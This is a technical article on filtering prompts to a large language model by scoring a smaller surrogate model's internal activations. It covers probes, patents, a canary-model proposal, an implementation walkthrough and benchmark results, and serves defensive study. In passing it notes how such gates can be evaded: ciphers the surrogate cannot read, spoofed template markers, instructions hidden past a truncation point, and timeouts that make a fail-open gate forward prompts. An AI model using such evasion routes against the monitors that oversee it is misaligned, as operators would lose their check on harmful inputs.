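# Screening prompts with a smaller surrogate model's internal activations

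## Background: activations, probes and surrogate models

Surrogate screening is a method of filtering the prompts that reach a large language model. A smaller language model, the surrogate, processes each prompt first, and a small classifier scores the surrogate's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes along the way. Only prompts with low scores go on to the production model, which answers users. (The surrogate is called a proxy in patents on the method and a canary in a 2026 proposal.) Operators mainly want to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail.

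Suppose a user pastes in a long e-mail and asks an assistant to summarize it. The gate splits the text into tokens and runs them through the surrogate once. This pass over the whole prompt is called prefill, and any model must complete it before producing the first token of a reply. During the pass, a forward-pass hook, which is a function attached to one of the surrogate's layers, copies that layer's output. The classifier turns this output into a score, say 0.12. The score is below the operator's threshold of 0.5, so the gate forwards the prompt to the production model, which starts its own prefill from the beginning. If the score had been 0.73, the gate would have blocked the prompt before the production model did any computation.

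The score used to screen a prompt comes entirely from the surrogate model, so how well it predicts what the production model would do depends on what the two models have in common.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with a vector and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and the smaller TinyLlama has 22 (Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas, 2024, *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis*). In Llama-3.1-8B, each token's vector contains 4,096 numbers.

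Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. For any one token:

h at layer l+1 = h at layer l + output of layer l

A transformer layer adds its output to each token's vector. If the vector enters a layer as (1.0, 0.5) and the layer's output is (0.2, −0.7), it leaves as (1.2, −0.2). The running total h is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Part of each layer's output comes from attention, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and the rest comes from a small network called an MLP, which then works on each token separately.

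In these models, attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire prompt. Probes therefore often read the activations at that token. Chat models have two candidates for the last token, because the software wraps each prompt in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text. The last token of the instruction is the first whose vector can reflect the whole request, while the last token of the template is the position from which the model computes the first token of its reply. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested both positions.

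Some designs combine all the tokens instead. Kawasaki and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over the whole prompt, which gives a vector of fixed size regardless of the prompt's length. But Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that on a snapshot of GPT-4o, averaging length-normalized vectors did substantially worse than using the last token alone. Averaging also tends to dilute the signal from a few harmful sentences in a long document. For that reason, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built classifiers that pick out the highest-scoring tokens.

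### Probes and concept directions

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a way to study what the middle of a neural network contains, and its use as a safety filter came later. The linear probe computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

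Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is an offset, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a toy model's vectors have three numbers, with w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1.5. If a prompt produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), then w·h = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. If another prompt produces h = (0.5, 1, −0.5), then w·h = −0.5. Adding b gives −2.0, and σ(−2.0) is about 0.12.

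To find w and b, an engineer runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the vectors and fits a logistic regression. The score depends on h only through the product w·h. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a change in h at right angles to w therefore leaves the score the same. So a surrogate's activations can differ a lot from the production model's without harming a probe, as long as the difference is at right angles to w.

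A concept direction is simpler still and needs no fitting procedure. It is the mean vector of the harmful prompts minus the mean vector of the harmless ones, scaled to length 1. Suppose two harmful prompts have vectors (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5), and two harmless prompts have vectors (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt at (2, 4) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The harmful mean scores 6.4 and the harmless mean 1.4, so with a threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, the gate would block the new prompt.

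Such a direction depends partly on how it is computed, so it is not necessarily the one place where a model represents harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared two directions from the same layer of the same model, one computed from the last token and the other from the maximum over all tokens. They were about 73 degrees apart, close to perpendicular, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A gate therefore has to read activations in deployment exactly as they were read in training.

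### Measuring errors

At a given threshold, a gate's detection rate is the share of bad prompts it blocks, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Harmless prompts vastly outnumber bad ones in ordinary use, so small false-positive rates matter a great deal. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is bad. A gate with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% stops 800 of the 1,000 bad prompts, and with them 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. Operators therefore aim much lower than 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that Anthropic's newer safeguards flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for the previous generation. (Those safeguards include probes on the production model itself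 and use no surrogate of the kind described here.)

AUROC summarizes a score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If three bad prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89.

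Researchers like AUROC because it makes classifiers easy to compare, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts when its false-positive rate is kept low. Llorente-Saguer fitted three kinds of detector on 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, scoring each model's detectors on that model's own activations. All three kinds had a mean AUROC above 0.96, but at a false-positive rate of 1% they caught 61%, 71% and 80% of the harmful prompts. On the same prompts, a publicly available safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30% at the same false-positive rate.

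### Quantization and the four kinds of surrogate

The most direct way to make a smaller stand-in for a model is quantization, which stores the same model's weights less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, but a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the weights have to be rounded. Suppose the 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.34 then becomes 0.3, and a weight of −0.27 becomes −0.3. With inputs of 2 and 1, the original weights give 0.68 − 0.27 = 0.41 and the rounded ones give 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30. Real schemes choose the values more carefully, but errors like this still enter the residual stream at every layer, so each later layer starts from a vector that is already slightly off.

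A quantized copy of the production model keeps its layer topology, meaning the number, order and width of its layers. A probe trained on layer 20 of the production model can therefore be applied to layer 20 of the copy, but engineers need to test whether its scores are still accurate there.

A surrogate can also be a copy of the production model cut off at a middle layer. If the copy keeps the first 16 of 32 layers at full precision, its activations up to that point should equal the production model's, because later layers cannot influence earlier ones during a forward pass. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) describes classifiers of this general kind, which apply logistic regression to the middle-layer activations of a shortened model. The copy cannot write the production model's reply because it lacks the later layers.

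The activations of a smaller model in the same family don't correspond exactly to those of the larger model. The developer has usually trained both models in similar ways, but their activation vectors differ in length. Tsatsos lists 3,584 numbers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-14B, so a probe with 5,120 weights can't be applied to the smaller model's vectors. Engineers have to train a new probe on the smaller model's own activations or learn a mapping between the two spaces.

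The fourth option is an unrelated open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An operator who reaches the production model only through another company's interface may have no other choice. Even equal width would not help much here. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating a model's whole residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, and there is no reason to expect them to match between two separately trained models.

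### What a gate can try to predict

A score may predict that the prompt is harmful, that the surrogate would comply with it, or that the production model would comply with it. These can easily differ for the same prompt. A harmful prompt with a clumsy jailbreak might work on a small surrogate with weak safety training but not on the production model. If a harmful request is written in a cipher that only the larger model can decode, the production model may answer it while the surrogate produces nothing useful to the attacker.

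Many detection studies address only whether the text is harmful. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a paper on telling jailbreaks from benign prompts by a model's intermediate activations, explicitly excludes the question of whether a jailbreak succeeds. Kawasaki and colleagues also did not require their attack prompts to work, reasonably, because a defender wants to know about failed attacks too. High accuracy in such a study is evidence of how well a method predicts the labels, but not of how any particular model would have responded.

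Whether a score tracks harmfulness or compliance depends partly on which token's activations are used. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, or as harmless and still refuse. In their experiments, activations at the last instruction token grouped prompts by harmfulness, and those at the last template token grouped them by whether the model refused.

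Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 models with Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Among harmful prompts that equal shares of the other models refused, they measured how well a model's score predicted which ones that model refused. The AUROC was 0.59 at the last instruction token, only slightly better than chance, and 0.76 at the last template token. Each score came from the model whose refusals it predicted, so a surrogate's score at the template token would mainly predict whether the surrogate itself would refuse. The score was also almost unrelated to refusal in the first 40% of the layers, which suggests that a copy of the target model with only its early layers would be of little use for predicting compliance, even if its activations were exact.

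An operator who wants to protect a production model presumably cares most about whether that model complies, and another model's compliance doesn't predict this reliably. Of 410 harmful prompts in one of Mishra and colleagues' test sets, the most permissive model refused 198 and the strictest refused 340. Any two of the 15 models disagreed on between 115 and 317 prompts. Reading the production model directly would not guarantee a good prediction either. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) warns that access to a model's own activations may be neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting its behaviour well.

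### Text classifiers and probes on the production model

Operators already have two other ways to screen prompts. A text classifier, often a second language model, labels a prompt based on its text. A probe on the production model uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

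A probe can also be more accurate than a text monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from Beam-501B-A23B, a Reflection AI model, using over a million labelled passages. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test conversations, while a text monitor running on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of a separate set of benign conversations. But that probe used the production model's own activations and a large, specialized training set, so the result does not carry over to a surrogate.

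A surrogate gate needs its own forward pass, whereas a probe on the production model uses activations that the model already computes. However, the gate can stop a prompt before the production model runs. Like a text classifier, it computes its score from the text alone. The surrogate's activations are therefore worth using only if they separate prompts better than an ordinary classifier does, or track the production model more closely.

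A probe on a model's activations may do no better than a classifier that sees only the prompt's text. Mishra and colleagues trained different detectors on the same examples and tested them on reworded prompts. Linear probes at the last instruction token, each trained on one model's activations, reached a median AUROC of 0.81 across 15 models. A small network using general-purpose sentence embeddings, with no access to any of the 15, also reached 0.81. The probes were clearly better on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, with an AUROC 0.11 higher than a logistic regression on the embeddings.

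## Published designs: patents and a 2026 conference proposal

HiddenLayer, a security company in Austin, Texas, holds several patents on screening prompts by a model's internal activations. Trea's listing of the company's patents, *HiddenLayer, Inc*, includes two titled "Prompt injection classifier using intermediate results": US 12,107,885, issued in October 2024, and US 12,137,118, issued a month later. Kawasaki and Davis (2026), *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis* (US 12,549,598, issued in February 2026), extends the method to models that accept images, audio or video as well as text. Kawasaki and Davis's 2024 paper with Abbas on residual-stream activations is for defenders who can read the protected model's activations directly, while the 2026 patent also covers reading those of a surrogate model.

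### The model proxy in HiddenLayer's design

A patent's claims set its legal limits, and a longer description explains how the invention might work. In claim 1 of the multimodal patent, an encoder converts the input into a form that the production model's layers can process. A classifier then reads the output of at least one of that model's own middle layers, so the claim doesn't require a surrogate. The user receives the model's answer only if the classifier finds nothing malicious.

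Claim 11 allows the activations to come from a proxy of the model instead, and claim 12 specifies that the proxy is a quantized version of the model. Claim 30 is an independent claim for this arrangement, in which the classifier reads a middle layer of the quantized version and the model itself answers harmless inputs. Claim 13 covers quantizing the production model before reading its activations, so it involves only one model.

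In FIG. 11 of the patent, the production model runs in the operator's environment, and the proxy runs in a separate monitoring environment with an analysis engine and a remediation engine that responds to bad prompts. The proxy processes the prompt, a classifier scores the outputs of some or all of its layers, and the analysis engine determines whether the production model may process the prompt too. The figure also allows the classifier to use the proxy's final output, which would make the proxy an ordinary text monitor. If a security vendor runs the monitoring environment, the operator has to send the vendor every prompt.

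Kawasaki and Davis define the proxy as one or more models that "mimic some or all of the behavior" of the production model. This could cover a quantized copy, a copy with its later layers removed, or a small model trained to imitate a large one. But they don't say how close the imitation has to be or how to measure it. They also don't say whether to train the classifier on the production model's activations or on the proxy's. Either is possible for a quantized copy, but training on the copy's activations seems safer because they already contain the rounding errors that will be present in use.

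The same patent also uses "proxy" for a network intermediary, which is software between the users and the production model that can intercept, change or block traffic. This "proxy 150" appears in ten of the system diagrams and contains no copy of the model. The model proxy is number 196 and appears only in FIG. 11. An earlier patent, HiddenLayer's *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, has the network intermediary in the same ten layouts but no model proxy, and its classifier works on embeddings of the prompt's text.

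HiddenLayer's product documentation also uses "proxy" in the network sense. According to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its "LLM proxy" routes requests to whichever model the customer's application has chosen, and detects injections with a classifier that looks for prompts similar in meaning to its training examples. One deployment can serve several models, so the proxy probably isn't a stand-in for any one of them. The product's existence is therefore no evidence that HiddenLayer has deployed the design in FIG. 11.

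### Classifiers and responses

The patent describes several ways to classify a prompt from its activations. One is to shorten the activation vectors first, using principal component analysis (PCA) or a random projection. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and keeps only the coordinates along those directions. Shortening each vector from 4,096 numbers to 50 would leave a linear classifier with only 50 weights to learn, which makes it easier to train on few examples. However, prompts may vary most in topic or length, so PCA could discard a smaller difference that separates attacks from harmless prompts.

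Kawasaki and Davis's own experiment suggests that this can happen. They recorded activations from Llama 2 7B and used PCA to reduce each vector to two numbers for plotting. The plots did not separate attacks from benign prompts cleanly, yet classifiers trained on the full vectors got almost every test prompt right. Two numbers is an extreme reduction, and 50 might have been enough, but an engineer would need to test that.

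Another option is to train a separate classifier for each layer. In the same experiment, the inventors trained one on each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers using XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A gate built this way produces 32 results per prompt, and the patent gives no rule for combining them. Suppose each classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and their mistakes are independent. If any single flag is enough to block a prompt, the gate blocks 1 − 0.999³² of harmless prompts, or about 3%. Mistakes at neighbouring layers probably overlap a good deal, so the real figure would be lower. Averaging the scores and setting one threshold avoids this increase in false flags.

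Claim 3 deals with mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The classifier can read the outputs of some experts in addition to, or instead of, the residual stream. This works only if the surrogate has corresponding experts, so the surrogate can be a quantized copy but not an unrelated model. Even in a quantized copy, rounding could change which expert the router picks when two have nearly equal scores. The classifier would then receive a different expert's output rather than a slightly altered output from the same expert.

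The classifier may also sort prompts by severity or by type of attack. The patent lists seven types, including encrypted requests and prompts that alternate between benign and malicious passages. To save computation, a simple classifier can first pick out the malicious prompts, and a more compute-intensive one can then identify the type of attack in those.

Once the gate has flagged a prompt, the patent allows four main responses:

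- **Block:** the production model never receives the prompt.
- **Flag:** the system raises an alert or labels the prompt for review.
- **Rewrite:** software deletes or changes the malicious parts and sends the rest to the production model.
- **Bar the sender:** the system blocks the sender's IP address, or rewrites later prompts from that address.

If the system rewrites a prompt, attackers still get an answer, so they may not realize that the system detected them. But a gate that rewrites prompts would need scores for individual tokens or passages, because a single score for the whole prompt does not show which sentences to remove.

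Blocking senders is risky when attacks are rare, because most flags are then usually mistakes. An IP address may also belong to an office or a mobile network with thousands of users. In its earlier patent, HiddenLayer suggests blocking a device by its hardware address or ending the current session when several clients share an IP address.

For all of the patent's measurements, Kawasaki and Davis compared results from Llama 2 7B with labels. They trained classifiers on the model's activations and tested them on activations from the same model. They then repeated this with a fine-tuned version quantized to 4 bits, training new classifiers on its activations. They did not train a classifier on one model and apply it to another, or check whether a proxy's classifications agreed with the production model's responses. A patent does not have to include such a test, but the case for FIG. 11 depends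 on the result.

### Hurd's canary model

HiddenLayer's quantized proxy requires the production model's weights, which users of a closed model don't have. Carl Hurd, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Starseer, proposed a design for users without those weights in March 2026 at Unprompted, a conference for AI security practitioners. *Glass-Box Security*, an unsigned third-party summary based on the talk's slides and a transcript, describes the design in detail.

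Hurd compares prompt filtering to antivirus software. Early antivirus products looked for known patterns in files, and attackers learned to change the patterns. Later products watched what programs did as they ran. Hurd thinks prompt filters are still at the earlier stage because they examine only text, and that defenders should monitor what happens inside the model. According to the talk's abstract, in Thinkst's *Glass-Box Security* (2026), this requires "a return to self-hosted infrastructure", where the operator runs the model and can read its activations.

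The canary model is a workaround for operators who cannot do that. They run a smaller open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1, alongside the closed production model and use the smaller model's activations as the warning signal. If the canary runs in line, the production model doesn't start until the canary has screened the prompt, so the canary acts as a full gate. If the two run in parallel, the user waits less, but the production model may already have started answering, or an agent may already have called a tool, when the alarm arrives.

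To set up the canary, engineers run thousands of labelled prompts through it and derive a reference vector for each concept, such as illegality, data theft or file deletion. Each new prompt then gets a score for how closely its activations match each vector. Hurd stressed that these scores have meaning only within one model. A score of 0.87 for file deletion in Llama 3.1 may not mean the same thing in another model, so engineers have to recalibrate the thresholds whenever they change the canary.

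Hurd also suggested detecting injections in retrieved documents by comparing activations before and after the new text arrives. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page, and the canary's file-deletion score is 0.1 for the request alone. If the score rises to 0.7 once the page is included, the page may contain an instruction to delete files, or it may be a harmless article about deleting files. A concept score measures how strongly a topic is present, so the operator still has to decide whether the topic is suspicious for that agent.

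According to the summary, Hurd gave no evidence that a canary's activations predict what a larger closed model would do. This matters little if a rule is meant to catch requests about robbing banks, because the canary only has to recognize such requests. It matters more when an agent runs a deletion command, because Hurd also wants to know whether the agent was following its user's intent throughout or was redirected by something it read. The canary can read the same messages and tool results, but its activations only show whether they redirected the canary, and the production model may have responded differently.

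A developer may also update the closed model without telling its customers. The canary would still give every prompt the same score, even if the new version complied with requests the old one refused.

Other groups have used parts of the idea. Zenity Labs, a security research group, built a malicious-prompt classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared it with asking the same model to judge prompts in words. Researchers presented GAVEL, which applies rules to small activation patterns, at the Black Hat USA conference in 2026, according to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026). A GAVEL rule for phishing might combine a pattern for "create content" with one for "personal information". Security teams could share the logic of such rules, but each model would presumably need its own pattern detectors.

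### Cosine similarity and scalar projection

Hurd's rules use two measures of how an activation vector h relates to a concept's reference vector v. He calls them intent and strength:

cosine similarity = (h·v) / (|h| |v|)

scalar projection = (h·v) / |v|

Here |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The scalar projection is how far h extends in the direction of v, so it doubles when h doubles.

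For example, the reference vector v = (0, 3, 4) has length √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5, and the activation h = (1, 2, 2) has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Their dot product is h·v = 0 + 6 + 8 = 14, so the cosine similarity is 14 / (3 × 5) ≈ 0.93 and the scalar projection of h onto v is 14 / 5 = 2.8. The table adds two more activations, one twice as long and one pointing in a different direction.

| Activation h | Length of h | Cosine similarity | Scalar projection | Projection ÷ length of h |
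|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 0.93 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| (2, 4, 4) | 6 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 0.93 |
| (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 0.51 | 3.6 | 0.51 |

The last column always equals the cosine similarity, because dividing (h·v) / |v| by |h| gives the cosine formula. *Glass-Box Security* gives an example rule that uses layers 12 and 18 and blocks a request or raises an alert when intent for file deletion is above 0.85 and strength is above 0.60. The summary describes strength both as the projection just defined and as the concept's size relative to the whole activation. The same site's shorter entry, also titled *Glass-Box Security*, states the second threshold as 0.60 "of total tensor magnitude". If strength is a share of the activation's length, it equals the cosine similarity, and the second condition is redundant because any activation that passes the 0.85 test also passes the 0.60 test.

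If the projection is not divided by the activation's length, the two conditions are different, but 0.60 is probably far too low. An activation with a cosine of 0.85 has a projection of 0.85 times its length, so it exceeds 0.60 whenever its length is above about 0.71. A vector of 4,096 numbers reaches that length when the numbers have a typical size of only 0.011. Engineers would have to set the threshold in the units of the model and layer. Hurd did say that there is no universal threshold and that engineers must find one for each model from data.

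Hurd added strength because a prompt can align slightly with a dangerous concept while being mostly about something else. He compared "How do I steal from a bank?" with "How do I steal a pen from a bank?", and expected theft to be a much larger part of the activation for the first. But cosine similarity already measures this. Its square is the share of the activation's squared length that lies along the reference direction, so a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to a 4% share. If theft is a smaller part of the activation for the pen question, the cosine is lower too, and a higher cosine threshold would separate the two prompts.

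The undivided projection can still help when harmful and harmless prompts point in nearly the same direction but differ in length. Suppose the reference direction is (0.6, 0.8), a harmless prompt's activation is (1, 1) and a harmful one's is (4, 5). Their cosine similarities are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 1.00, while their projections are 1.4 and 6.4. But an activation's length can depend on the layer and the token as well as on the concept, so a rule that uses the projection has to keep the layer and token fixed.

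Comparing the undivided projection with a threshold t is also the same as using a linear probe with weights v / |v| and offset −t. Fitting a probe finds the weights that best separate the labelled prompts, whereas Hurd's reference vector comes from examples of the concept. An operator with enough labelled data therefore has good reason to try a fitted probe first. However, a security engineer can combine named concepts in a readable rule without training a new classifier for each one.

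### A surrogate gate, step by step

The steps below combine HiddenLayer's and Hurd's designs with ordinary engineering practice, because neither describes a complete procedure. The classifier is a linear probe.

1. **Train the classifier in advance.** Engineers run labelled prompts through the surrogate, save activations from several layers and train a probe on each. They keep the layer that works best on prompts the probes have not seen. If the goal is to predict the production model's behaviour, they need to send the same prompts to the production model and label them by its responses.

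2. **Apply the chat template.** The gate wraps the incoming prompt in the surrogate's own template, including any system prompt and earlier messages that were present in training. If a user types text that looks like a template marker, the software must treat it as ordinary text. Otherwise an attacker could appear to end the user's message and begin a new one.

3. **Tokenize.** The surrogate's tokenizer splits the text into tokens. An unrelated surrogate may split it differently from the production model, especially if the text contains a cipher or rare characters. If the prompt is too long for the surrogate, the gate should divide it into overlapping pieces and score each one. Cutting off the end would let an attacker hide instructions there.

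4. **Run prefill with hooks.** PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, calls a hook each time its layer finishes. The hook receives the layer's output, copies the part it needs and returns nothing. (If it returned a value, PyTorch would pass that value on in place of the layer's output.) The surrogate can stop after the last hooked layer, because the gate does not need a reply.

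5. **Select the tokens.** For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the full output is about 4.1 million numbers, or 8 megabytes at 16 bits each. The last token alone takes 8 kilobytes. If the surrogate handles several prompts of different lengths together, it may pad the shorter ones with filler tokens, and the hook has to find the last real token in each. Hurd recommended hooking only the residual stream, at a few selected layers, to keep the volume of data manageable.

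6. **Compute the score.** The gate applies any dimension reduction exactly as in training and then computes the probe's score.

7. **Compare the score with the threshold.** Engineers set the threshold on harmless prompts that they did not use for training. With 10,000 such prompts and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would choose the tenth-highest score, so that the gate blocks ten of them. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticize evaluations that tune a separate threshold for each dataset. They used a single setting across 16 public benchmarks and capped false positives at 1%. A live gate needs a single setting too, because prompts do not arrive sorted by dataset.

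8. **Act on the decision.** If the score is below the threshold, the gate sends the original prompt, without the surrogate's template, to the production model. Otherwise the gate blocks, flags or rewrites the prompt. An agent's tool results are new input, so the gate has to repeat steps 2 to 8 before the production model reads each one.

9. **Handle failures.** The surrogate may crash, run out of memory or exceed its time limit. The gate then has no score and must follow a rule that the operator has set in advance.

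Neither design includes a rule for step 9. If the surrogate returns no score, a gate that fails open forwards the prompt anyway. This keeps the service available, but an attacker who can make the surrogate time out, perhaps with a very long prompt, can bypass the gate. A gate that fails closed blocks the prompt, which prevents this attack but makes the whole service depend on the surrogate. If the surrogate timed out on 0.1% of requests, timeouts alone would block twice the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer safeguards flagged.

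An operator can also fall back on a fast text classifier when the surrogate fails, and block prompts only if the classifier fails too. For an agent that can delete files or send money, the gate could let the production model answer but withhold its access to tools until the surrogate returns a score.

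## Tests on labelled prompts

Most of the evidence for surrogate gates comes from tests on labelled prompts. Researchers run prompts labelled malicious or harmless through a single language model, train a classifier on its activations, and count how often the classifier's predictions match the labels on new prompts. These tests don't include a production model, so they don't show whether one would comply with the malicious prompts.

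### Early results near 100%

In a 2024 study, Kawasaki and colleagues ran 50,000 prompts through Llama 2 7B and trained one classifier for each of its 32 layers. Half of the prompts were attacks from HackAPrompt 2023, a competition in which people tried to make a language model output "I have been PWNED", and half were harmless prompts from Open-Orca, a public collection of training data for chat models. On the 10% of prompts held out for testing, accuracy was about 99.9% at every layer. The matching experiment in *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis* gave a mean accuracy of 99.93%.

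These figures may partly measure how well the classifiers recognized a prompt's source. Every attack came from the competition and every harmless prompt from Open-Orca, so a classifier could label every prompt correctly by identifying only its source. If every competition entry contained "PWNED" and no Open-Orca prompt did, the rule "block anything containing PWNED" would score 100% on this test but miss every attack with a different goal.

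To check that the classifiers had learned a real difference, the researchers shuffled the labels at random and trained again. Accuracy fell to 51% or less, about what guessing would give, which shows that the original classifiers weren't just fitting noise. But the PWNED rule would also fall to 50%, because random labels have no connection to any word in the prompt. The check therefore can't distinguish a classifier that recognizes attacks from one that recognizes the prompts' sources.

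Two other controls were more informative. When Kawasaki and colleagues restricted both groups of prompts to the same range of lengths, accuracy stayed at 99.9%, so prompt length did not explain the result. Accuracy was just as high on Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored, a model that rarely refuses, so the classifiers did not depend on signs that the model was about to refuse.

The researchers also trained a classifier on what they call layer 0, the vectors that enter the first transformer layer. These are little more than the vectors the model looks up for each token, so their average over a prompt mainly reflects which tokens occur and how often. This classifier did as well on the easy datasets as those trained on the later layers of Llama 2 7B. Vocabulary alone was apparently enough to classify these prompts, and if so, a gate would not need a surrogate for them.

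The model's own processing mattered more on WildJailbreak, a dataset in which harmful and harmless prompts both use role-play. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then levelled off. The classifiers averaged 82.5% accuracy and wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless prompts. Classifiers on TinyLlama, a smaller model of a more realistic size for a surrogate, reached 74.0% and wrongly flagged 41%.

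New kinds of attack were even harder to detect. Using another dataset, Kawasaki and colleagues left all persuasion-based attacks out of the training data, then tested the classifiers on them. With Llama 2 7B as the surrogate model, the classifiers missed 83% of these attacks, and overall accuracy was 58%.

The 2024 results in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* have a similar weakness. The paper's method, LEC, used only the first 12 of Qwen 2.5 0.5B's 24 layers and reached an F1 score of 0.95 at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and 1.0 is perfect.) GPT-4o scored 0.82 when asked to label the same prompts. However, all the unsafe prompts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, and only LEC had trained on examples from both. LEC overtook GPT-4o after 15 training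 examples, as one would expect if the two sources were easy to tell apart.

LEC's test on prompt injections was fairer, because both classes came from a single dataset. LEC scored 0.98 and GPT-4o scored 0.92. But the Qwen model cut down to a single layer still scored 0.96, so fairly simple patterns in the text may have been enough to separate the classes in this dataset too.

### Holding out whole datasets

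In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers on datasets entirely absent from their training data to measure how much such shortcuts inflate scores. Fomin works at Zenity, the security company behind Zenity Labs. The study used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in e-mails and tool results, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless text included e-mails from the energy company Enron and ordinary instructions.

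The reading model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fomin saved the output of its final layer at the token that ends the user's message, then fitted a logistic regression to these vectors. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training the classifier on the rest and testing it on the one held out. Fomin counted two password datasets as one, which made 17 rounds. Over all the held-out prompts combined, the AUROC was 0.912.

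The drop varied a lot between datasets. On the Enron e-mails, which are all harmless, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so a gate trained without such e-mails would block more than one in six of them. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but barely changed on another. Even between two datasets of harmful requests, the results differed widely, with the classifier catching 91% of the requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. An operator can't tell in advance which of these datasets its traffic will resemble.

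Fomin confirmed that the activations contain plenty of information about which dataset a prompt came from. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset, was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those the dataset determines the label. This cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, which still averaged 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contained a substantial share of both classes.

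To remove information about sources from the activations, Fomin found the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and deleted them from every vector. This lowered overall held-out accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of injected e-mails and fell by 34 on a set of injected tool results. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. Fomin tried seven remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

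The same experiment on other reading models gives some idea of how to choose a surrogate. Fomin trained a new classifier for each model:

| Reading model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

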